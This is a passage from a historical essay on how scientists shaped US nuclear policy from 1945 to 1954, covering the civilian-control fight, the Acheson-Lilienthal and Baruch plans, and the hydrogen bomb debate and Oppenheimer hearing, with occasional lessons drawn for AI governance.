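The events of 1945 support them. Szilard had the expertise but got no further than Byrnes. Franck's committee had good arguments, and Stimson received at least a summary of them. Bard and Grew also held high office, and they failed too. It is hard to think of anything the Chicago scientists could have done that summer to change the outcome, short of persuading Truman or Byrnes.

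The Atomic Energy Act fits this pattern much less well. In October 1945 the War Department, the President and three of the four members of the Scientific Panel all backed the May-Johnson bill. Its opponents were mostly young, held no government office and were not the decision-makers, yet they stopped the bill and got a civilian commission.

Burja and Lerangis would probably answer that this was a smaller victory than it looks. Lerangis describes the result as "civilian—but not scientist—control", and stresses that Szilard remained outside the group that made the decisions. On this view, the scientists supplied arguments to politicians who already wanted to take the bomb away from the generals, and could not stop those politicians when they wanted secrecy in February. They could also point to the word "reliably", since one success in two years is not a very good record.

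The answer is partly convincing, especially on secrecy, but it uses Szilard's goals, rather than the federation's, to judge whether the campaign succeeded. In the 1920s Szilard had imagined an order of gifted, self-denying people, which he called the Bund, who would guide society, and he did want scientists to have authority over the bomb. The federation wanted an end to the May-Johnson bill and the Army out of the laboratories. It got the first and most of the second. If only people who end up in charge count as having had influence, then the claim that one has to be in charge to have influence is true by definition.

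Lerangis's explanation of why Szilard failed also supports a weaker conclusion. He says that Szilard could get scientists to sign petitions but had no organisation behind him and little political skill. Vannevar Bush, by contrast, spent months lining up support in Washington before Roosevelt approved his wartime research agency in under ten minutes. These are reasons for scientists to organise and learn how a government works, not to give up unless they can run it. Bush ran the agency but still never managed to put his plan for international control in front of Roosevelt.

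The biggest difference between July and October 1945 was that the government now needed a majority in both houses of Congress. In July a handful of men were making the decision in secret, and all of those who mattered had made up their minds. No newspaper could mention the subject, so the scientists had nobody else to appeal to. In October they could fail to persuade the secretary of war and Oppenheimer and still win by persuading senators. Many senators also welcomed the scientists' proposal, since a civilian commission would answer to Congress in a way that Groves never had.

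Hansen draws a much more hopeful lesson in The Atlantic. He offers the Chicago scientists as a model for people who develop AI, because they accepted a duty to help society deal with the dangers of what they had made and insisted that civilians make decisions about it openly. He also claims that the arrangements they fostered helped prevent nuclear weapons from being used in war again, which is very hard to show. Civilian control did not restrain weapons building, and under the commission the American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs to some 18,000 by 1960. Nor did it bring much openness. Franck's report did not reach the public until 1 May 1946, when it appeared in the magazine that Rabinowitch had helped to found, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016).

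The scientists' influence faded soon after the Act passed. Von Hippel says this happened because the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching, as most of them had wanted to do all along. After Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to spying for Moscow, the government put scientists who favoured arms control under heavy surveillance, and the FBI's files on the federation grew. The federation declined until 1970.

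## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

While the younger scientists were fighting over the May-Johnson bill and its successor, J. Robert Oppenheimer came closer to shaping foreign policy than Bohr or Szilard had. In March 1946 he and four other consultants finished a plan to put the world's uranium mines and bomb-material plants under an international authority. Three months later the United States presented a revised version to the United Nations as its official position. By the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed, though they had not formally ended.

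### How Oppenheimer came to draft it

Henry Stimson was the first to get the Cabinet to seriously consider international control, after changing his mind several times. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell Moscow nothing without a real concession in return, such as liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union. He still wanted those reforms in July 1945, but by September he had decided that Moscow would never grant them and that the bomb was too dangerous for the United States to keep waiting. His memorandum of 11 September proposed a covenant with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop a bomb, and the Western powers would agree not to use theirs and would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

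In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 study from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe consider Stimson's proposal poorly thought out because it included no safeguards or penalties. The proposal also confused the Cabinet, and some members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his coming retirement made it easier for him to take up an idealistic cause.

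In November Vannevar Bush proposed a more detailed plan. Countries would first share basic science through a UN agency, then open their plants to inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, now secretary of state, had found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets, and he adopted a modified version of the plan. That month Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control. Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

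The United States now needed a detailed proposal to take to the commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, partly to keep the subject in the State Department and away from Congress. Its other members were Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee appointed a board of consultants to study the facts first, although Groves would have preferred his own technical advisers. The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The other members were Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and then did most of the drafting.

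The consultants worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They had expected only to list alternatives, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, but they agreed unanimously on a single plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the plan on 16 March. Oppenheimer got much further than Bohr had, mainly because the government had asked for a plan and had few other people who could write one.

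### Why the board rejected inspection

The board concluded that a system in which countries promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked offered "no prospect of security" as long as each country ran its own plants. The board had started with this idea, as had most people who thought about controlling the bomb.

Peaceful and military atomic work are nearly identical until a late stage. A reactor that supplies electricity can also make plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector can know what a plant is doing without knowing what its owner intends. The board thought inspectors would have to watch every step on every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. According to one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists and probably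 even students were working.

The board doubted that good people would become inspectors. It expected a force that only policed others to attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would struggle to find a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Every visit would call the host country's honesty into question, which the board expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Countries would also go on competing for ore and building plants, and each would have a reason to cheat because it suspected the others of cheating.

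A simple calculation shows how much a plant's owner could hide. The board published no production figures, so these are only illustrative. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 kilograms of bomb material a year, its accounts can be wrong by 1 percent, and a bomb takes 10 kilograms, as the British estimated in 1941. The time needed to collect enough for one bomb without exceeding the normal error is

time = material per bomb ÷ (error × annual output) = 10 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000) = 1 year.

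A plant a tenth of the size would take ten years, while five plants of the original size would together take about ten weeks. The accountants would have to cut their error to 0.1 percent to extend the time at the original plant to ten years.

This assumes that the error is always in the same direction. If the plant balances its books every month and each month's error is random, the errors partly cancel out, and the total uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of months. It reaches about 2.9 kilograms after one year and 10 kilograms after twelve. But a faulty scale is wrong in the same direction every month, and a government that runs the plant can tamper with the scale. More careful accounting is therefore of limited use while the government under suspicion keeps the books, so the board proposed that an international authority run the plants and do the accounting.

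### The Atomic Development Authority

The board divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity was dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the ore, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on all dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, and run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. The board thought that without this research, the Authority would not recognise a new route to a bomb when somebody else found one.

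Countries and private companies could do everything else, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building power stations. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, a chemically identical form of the same element, to spoil it for bombs. All this fuel had to come from the Authority's own plants, which would also generate power. The board therefore expected about half of the world's atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

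The board relied too much on denaturing, which was Oppenheimer's idea. Adding uranium-238 to uranium-235 makes it useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again, and the board admitted that a country with a large plant and enough skill could do so. Nobody found a dependable equivalent for plutonium. Groves and some scientists criticised denaturing soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the board could have foreseen the problem. The Authority would therefore probably have had to keep more of the industry for itself than the board hoped.

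Governments have also disagreed about where the boundary lies. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have centred on that disagreement. The board expected the boundary to move as technology changed and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it, but left open which changes would need governments' consent.

The Authority would still do some inspection, but mostly as part of other work. Its engineers would visit power stations to give advice, and could see whether anyone had tampered with the reactor. Its geologists would notice unauthorized mines while looking for ore. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the country to let the Authority in.

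### How much warning the plan would give

Under the board's plan, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal. Opening one would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what it was for, whereas under an ordinary ban on bombs a mine is legal until someone shows that its ore is going into weapons. The board conceded that a country might hide a single illegal operation, but thought that nobody could hide a whole programme, from the mine to the bomb, large enough to be a threat.

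The amount of warning depended on where the cheating started. A country that took the fuel from one licensed power station would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant, and set up a weapons plant. The board thought such a country might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. A country starting from nothing would take longer.

The quickest way to get a bomb would be to seize one of the Authority's plants, and the board did not estimate how long that would take. It accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the army of the country it stood in. It therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. This would protect against a surprise attack but not against an atomic war. If the system broke down, the great powers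 would start an arms race from roughly equal positions, and each would know that the race had begun.

The plan was a lot for the Americans to accept. It meant building large plants in other countries, presumably including the Soviet Union, when all the existing ones were in the United States. The board argued that countries that feared the United States would not feel secure until those plants were built.

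### What the Americans would disclose, and when

Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with the board before accepting the report. In its covering letter, the committee emphasized the order in which the United States would share its knowledge. Delegates at the UN would first need enough theory to judge whether the plan could work. The committee estimated that disclosing this theory might save a well-equipped country as much as one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The Authority would get most of the remaining science once governments had set it up, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the knowledge of how to build a bomb last.

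The Authority would take control of ore, plants, and weapons in a similar order, with ore first and weapons last. The United States could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan, and even after the Authority opened, and the report set no date for stopping. The report also did not specify whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the board was probably vague on purpose, because some people wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to have them.

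To reassure Americans, the board pointed out that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The State Department published the report and sold it for 20 cents, which meant that Soviet diplomats could also read this reassurance.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Baruch was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives. Truman also gave him the power to shape policy. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He chose friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. The scientists were unhappy about the appointment but could not prevent it, and Truman soon regretted it.

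The Baruch Plan, presented in June 1946, kept the Authority but gave it less to own. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch left mining and refining to private industry. If so, he also weakened the board's warning system, because a uranium mine the Authority didn't own would no longer be illegal in itself, and inspectors would again have to work out where the ore was going.

Baruch cared more about punishment, which the board had said little about. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters so that a violator could not use it to protect itself. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could block the Council's decisions with a veto.

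Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, thought the veto was irrelevant. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and a vote in the Council would not stop them. They were probably right. Abolishing the veto would have added little to American security, but it required Moscow to agree in public that a body full of American allies could order its punishment. Baruch had told Americans that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give way later.

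### The Soviet proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal on 19 June for a treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would have to destroy their existing weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases the mines and runs all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
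| American bombs | Given up late, with no date | Given up late, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Early steps | Share some theory; survey and take control of ore | Survey resources, including Soviet ones | Ban the bomb; exchange scientific information |
| Penalties | Largely left open | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| Veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

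The two governments disagreed most fundamentally about what should happen first. The Americans wanted to see the Soviet mines and plants before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone before they accepted any controls. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs for most of the transition. Wallace similarly complained that the Soviets had only "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

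The Soviet proposal was no more realistic. It would have disarmed the United States in three months and left each government to punish its own violations. Historians believe that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept it and meant it as propaganda, and perhaps as a way to learn more about the American programme.

By the middle of 1946 the American administration had also given up hope and was negotiating mainly for appearances. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York making friendly remarks, then attacked the plan in the General Assembly and called Baruch conceited. At the end of December the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a rejection, because the plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

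The talks dragged on without much purpose. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had lost faith in them, and he asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw the United States from the negotiations.

### Why the plan failed

A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would have made the Soviet refusal look worse but probably would not have prevented it. Baruch added demands that Moscow was bound to dislike, including one that had little practical value. But some of the worst features of his plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Like his plan, the report let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process and started with a survey of every country's ore.

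Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima, ten months before Baruch spoke. He also firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. This recollection by a lifelong Soviet diplomat is not strong evidence, but it fits what historians know about Stalin's priorities.

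Stalin also had a sensible reason to fear inspection. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. American planners struggled to choose targets because they did not know where the Soviet facilities were, and a survey would have revealed the locations. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have given the Americans enough information to reassure them without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. The same objection applies to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because the geologists in its plan would have needed access to much of the country.

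The Americans did not want to lose their monopoly. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger, and some expected it to be useful in diplomacy. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep the secret for long.

Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, traces this reluctance to the war. In 1940 a British mission shared Britain's radar and atomic research with the Americans without asking for anything in return. By 1943 the two allies were quarrelling over patents and over who had stopped sharing with whom, and officials rejected plans for a three-way agreement with the Soviets. Turchetti argues that these disputes left officials less willing to share by the end of the war. This helps explain why so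 many people in Washington saw atomic information as something to bargain with, and why Bush and Conant, who had proposed a free exchange in 1944, had trouble persuading them.

Secrecy made the monopoly look more valuable than it was. Groves based his twenty-year forecast partly on the belief that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium ore. That effort was secret, so hardly anyone could question his reasoning. Truman relied on Groves and in early 1946 expected a long monopoly. One war plan from that January called for 196 atomic bombs, but even at the end of the year the country had only about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were.

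Truman also ignored the experts who had clearance, which secrecy does not explain. Bush and Conant sat on Acheson's committee, and the published report predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Truman ignored Oppenheimer mainly because he disliked him. At their first meeting, in October 1945, Oppenheimer talked about having blood on his hands, and Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. Scientists outside the government might have put pressure on Truman, but they were busy with the domestic bill. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 they spent far more effort on civilian control than on studying their government's plans for international control.

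Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. This seems right, since Stalin's attitude alone would have been enough to defeat it, and the American insistence on keeping the bomb until the plan's final stage probably would have been too. The conclusion is less secure on the Soviet side, which, as they acknowledge, historians have studied much less. Nobody ever offered Stalin the Acheson-Lilienthal plan without Baruch's additions, let alone a version in which the Americans stopped making bombs at the start.

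### What AI policy analysts take from it

Zaidi and Dafoe are more struck by how far the plan got than by its failure. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world officially proposed to give it up. They think this was possible because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and international politics was already in upheaval after a terrible war. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, were used to the idea of new global institutions, and respected the scientists who were calling for control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that in similar circumstances, governments might seriously consider proposals about AI that would normally seem naive. They also warn that the dangers of a future technology may not be as visible before governments try to control it.

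The chance for an agreement was short-lived, as Acheson's committee first met in January 1946 and Truman had lost interest by the summer. Much of the support also came from people who were never strongly committed, such as Baruch, who preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions.

How encouraging this precedent is depends on how sincere the Americans were. If Truman and Byrnes would have carried out an agreement, for a few months a radical plan had some chance of becoming reality. The historian Shane Maddock is more cynical and regards Baruch's version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". On his view, the episode mostly shows that a government will propose something radical when it expects the other side to refuse. The consultants clearly believed in their original report, but they did not conduct the negotiations.

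Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead cannot be expected to look fair to that country's rivals. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In their view, that treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

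The lesson is sensible, but 1946 supports it only if better terms might have changed Stalin's mind. If he was going to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered, the plan's unfairness gave him a good argument but had little effect on his decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits the lesson poorly, because most of the world signed it even though it let only five countries keep nuclear weapons. This suggests that an agreement can succeed while preserving some countries' lead, at least when the others can't easily catch up or don't much want to. The Soviet Union could catch up in 1946 and wanted to, and the same is true of China in AI today.

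Others conclude that the board asked for too much. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay written with superintelligent AI in mind, suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than an agency with limited powers of enforcement. The history of nuclear energy partly supports this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, owns no mines or power stations. It inspects member countries' plants, roughly the arrangement the board had rejected as hopeless.

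The International Atomic Energy Agency has lasted for decades, so the Lilienthal board was too pessimistic about whether governments would tolerate inspectors. Its doubt that inspectors would find everything was better founded. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. The agency can't punish a country, but it can report one to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have their veto.

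## The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949 and Oppenheimer's loss of clearance

The members of the General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, had repeatedly chosen Oppenheimer as their chairman. On 30 October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the committee advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his advice on the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him.

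### A bomb with no upper limit

The hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, would fuse light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Its main fuel was to be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the plan was to ignite the deuterium with an atomic bomb, helped by tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Tritium had to be made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium. Deuterium cost only cents per gram, and once designers could ignite it, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by using more.

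*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that hardly anyone in the dispute had held one position throughout. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had recommended work on the Super, and the General Advisory Committee had endorsed slow research on it since early 1947. A week before the committee met, Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, a fellow member, that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He feared that the country would come to see it as the way to keep the peace. That fear had become more realistic since the Soviet test, because several scientists, a commissioner and a powerful senator were now demanding a crash programme.

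Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October, while Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. The committee heard from diplomats, physicists and generals, including General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that the Super's chief value would be psychological. Conant opposed the bomb on moral grounds from the start. Fermi and Isidor Rabi initially favoured going ahead but opposed it by the end of the weekend. David Lilienthal, now chairman of the commission, thought that the committee might well have supported the bomb without Conant.

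### The report and its two annexes

The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not object to nuclear weapons in general. It called for more fissile material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and strongly favoured work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient.

The committee thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the Super had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. But theory could not settle whether it would work, and only a full test would add much confidence. The committee also doubted that the weapon would be good value. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area.

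In December, Lee DuBridge, a member and the president of Caltech, compared the cost of the Super with that of atomic bombs. He reckoned that thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would need the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would use reactor time that could produce four more, so eight atomic bombs could be made in place of each Super. After allowing for other expenses, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed.

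All eight members hoped that the world could avoid the weapon and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort to develop it. They asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviets did.

Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others signed the majority annex, which said that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They warned that it could devastate a vast area and might become "a weapon of genocide". They believed that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that by holding back, the United States would set "some limitations on the totality of war" by example.

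Fermi and Rabi used even stronger language in their minority annex, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the President announce that Americans thought it wrong to begin such a programme, and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Nobody could perfect the bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside, so the pledge would not need inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The demand for such inspectors had helped to defeat the plan of 1946.

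Galison and Bernstein think the committee never explained why its members had supported slow work for almost three years and then recommended none. They also read the minority, Fermi and Rabi, as implying that America would need the bomb if the Soviets built one. That reading is doubtful, because Fermi and Rabi wrote that atomic bombs would be adequate retaliation for the "production or use" of a Super. They presumably thought the country would be safe even if Moscow broke the pledge, but then it is unclear why they wanted other countries to sign before the United States committed itself.

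### The case for building it

Edward Teller had argued since 1945 that nobody could prevent the hydrogen bomb, only delay it. In a memorandum two weeks before the committee met, he warned that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied for the bomb in Washington. Of the four members of the 1945 Scientific Panel, Lawrence and Arthur Compton now supported it, while Oppenheimer and Fermi opposed it.

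Lewis Strauss, a financier on the commission, told Truman that moral reasons would not stop a "government of atheists" from building the weapon, and that the United States had to be as well armed as any possible enemy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the law on civilian control, challenged the moral argument by asking what the ethical difference was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. DuBridge conceded that the line was hard to draw, but replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was a reason to improve it rather than make it worse.

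The Joint Chiefs advised Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They estimated that finding out whether it would work would cost $100 million to $200 million, which they considered affordable. They denied that they meant to destroy large cities as an end in itself, and wrote that war itself was immoral and that the blame fell on whoever started it.

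The supporters' best argument was that the Soviet Union was unlikely to hold back, and that the United States couldn't confirm Soviet restraint just by asking. They were much less convincing about what the bomb was for. Robert LeBaron, who headed the liaison committee between the Pentagon and the commission, admitted in November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how to use it.

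### Truman's decision

On 9 November the commissioners voted three to two against the Super. Rabi later regretted that he and his colleagues had gone home after their October meeting while the Super's supporters kept lobbying. After newspapers reported the debate, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public, so the committee's members could not appeal to the press as the opponents of the May-Johnson bill had. The most important senator on atomic matters also opposed them.

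Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, to advise him. Acheson, who had worked with Oppenheimer on the 1946 plan, listened to him again but was baffled. According to an associate, he asked how setting an example could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm. At a seven-minute meeting with Truman on 31 January 1950, the three recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant.

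That day Truman announced that the commission would continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He also ordered officials not to release any more information about it without his approval. Lilienthal said that telling the advisory committee was "like a funeral party". In a poll, 73 percent of the public supported the bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with Moscow first.

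Truman learned the next day that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the case definitely influenced his second directive, in March, which accelerated the programme. Truman was by then preparing to produce a bomb that nobody knew how to build. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) called it "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. The existing design proved unworkable, but in early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked. The first test, in November 1952, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT.

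Oppenheimer said in 1954 that if the committee had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, its report would have had a different tone. Technical doubts about the bomb may therefore have mattered more to him than the moral language of the annex suggests.

### Would Moscow have held back?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reexamined the decision after the government declassified most of the report in 1974. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes that Stalin would have ignored American restraint and asks what the United States would have lost by holding back. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. It was not a true superbomb, in which a small fission explosion ignites a charge of fusion fuel that can be any size. The United States had already tested an ordinary fission bomb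 of 500 kilotons, so that test would at most have brought the Soviets level with the United States.

York thinks the 1953 test would have set off an American crash programme with better computers and wider support than the one of 1950. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a superbomb by April 1956. His two alternative histories differ only in when the Soviets build their own superbomb.

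| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In the probable case, the Soviets would have developed the weapon later because they would not have learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed. Even in the worst case they would have been only a few months ahead, and it takes years to turn a test device into an arsenal. York also sees a chance, well below even, that a delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power and could have agreed to do without the weapon.

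Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident, thought that Stalin would never have held back from developing the weapon. In a 1989 passage quoted by the historian Gorelik (2020) in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the new weapon's potential. They would have taken an American halt for either a trick or a sign of weakness, and continued in both cases. Gorelik adds that a report from Fuchs led Moscow to expand its work in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's announcement. Within months Sakharov had proposed the layered design that the Soviets tested in 1953.

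Sakharov is the better guide to Stalin, but he does not refute York, whose argument already assumes that the Soviets would have gone ahead. York's guess about how long they would have taken is weaker. He suggests that fallout from the 1952 test may have helped them. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of it, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Gorelik believes that Sakharov reached the final design independently. Simply knowing that the Americans had succeeded could still have sped up the Soviet work. Even if the Soviets would have taken no longer without the American test, the United States would have been reasonably safe in York's worst case.

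The committee's advice probably carried less risk than its critics feared, though its members probably also overestimated their chance of stopping the bomb. The United States never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer urged the government to put off the first test. Vannevar Bush, who sat on the panel, later called it a grave error to go ahead without seeking an agreement against such tests.

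### The charges

After Truman's decision, Oppenheimer offered to give up the chair of the advisory committee, but officials turned him down. He left the committee in 1952 and remained a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief of staff, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, alleging that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent (*William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*, Borden, 1953). Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated the allegation. Strauss was by then chairman of the commission.

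Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, brought the formal charges. He was the former colonel who had passed Szilard's petition on to Groves. Most of *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, and an incident in which Haakon Chevalier, a friend at Berkeley, had approached him about passing information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then gave security officers a false story.

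The final charge concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols accused him of persuading other scientists not to work on it and of failing to cooperate fully after Truman's decision. He also wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral and political grounds and by claiming that it was not feasible. Nichols contrasted that last claim with the committee's own estimate of a better than even chance of success, implying that Oppenheimer had not believed what he said. York cites the same estimate as evidence that the committee did not exaggerate the difficulties to support its moral case. He thinks it could hardly have been more positive about the bomb's prospects, given what anyone knew in 1949.

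### The hearing and the votes

A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The government's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use classified files that the defence could not see, and the FBI was listening in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers. The critic Diana Trilling estimated in *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) that the dispute over the hydrogen bomb took up about two-thirds of the transcript.

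Robb used the majority annex to make Oppenheimer look evasive. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. Robb then read out the annex's statement that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer had to agree that the annex included it.

Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if public matters rested in other hands. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary and told the board, "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

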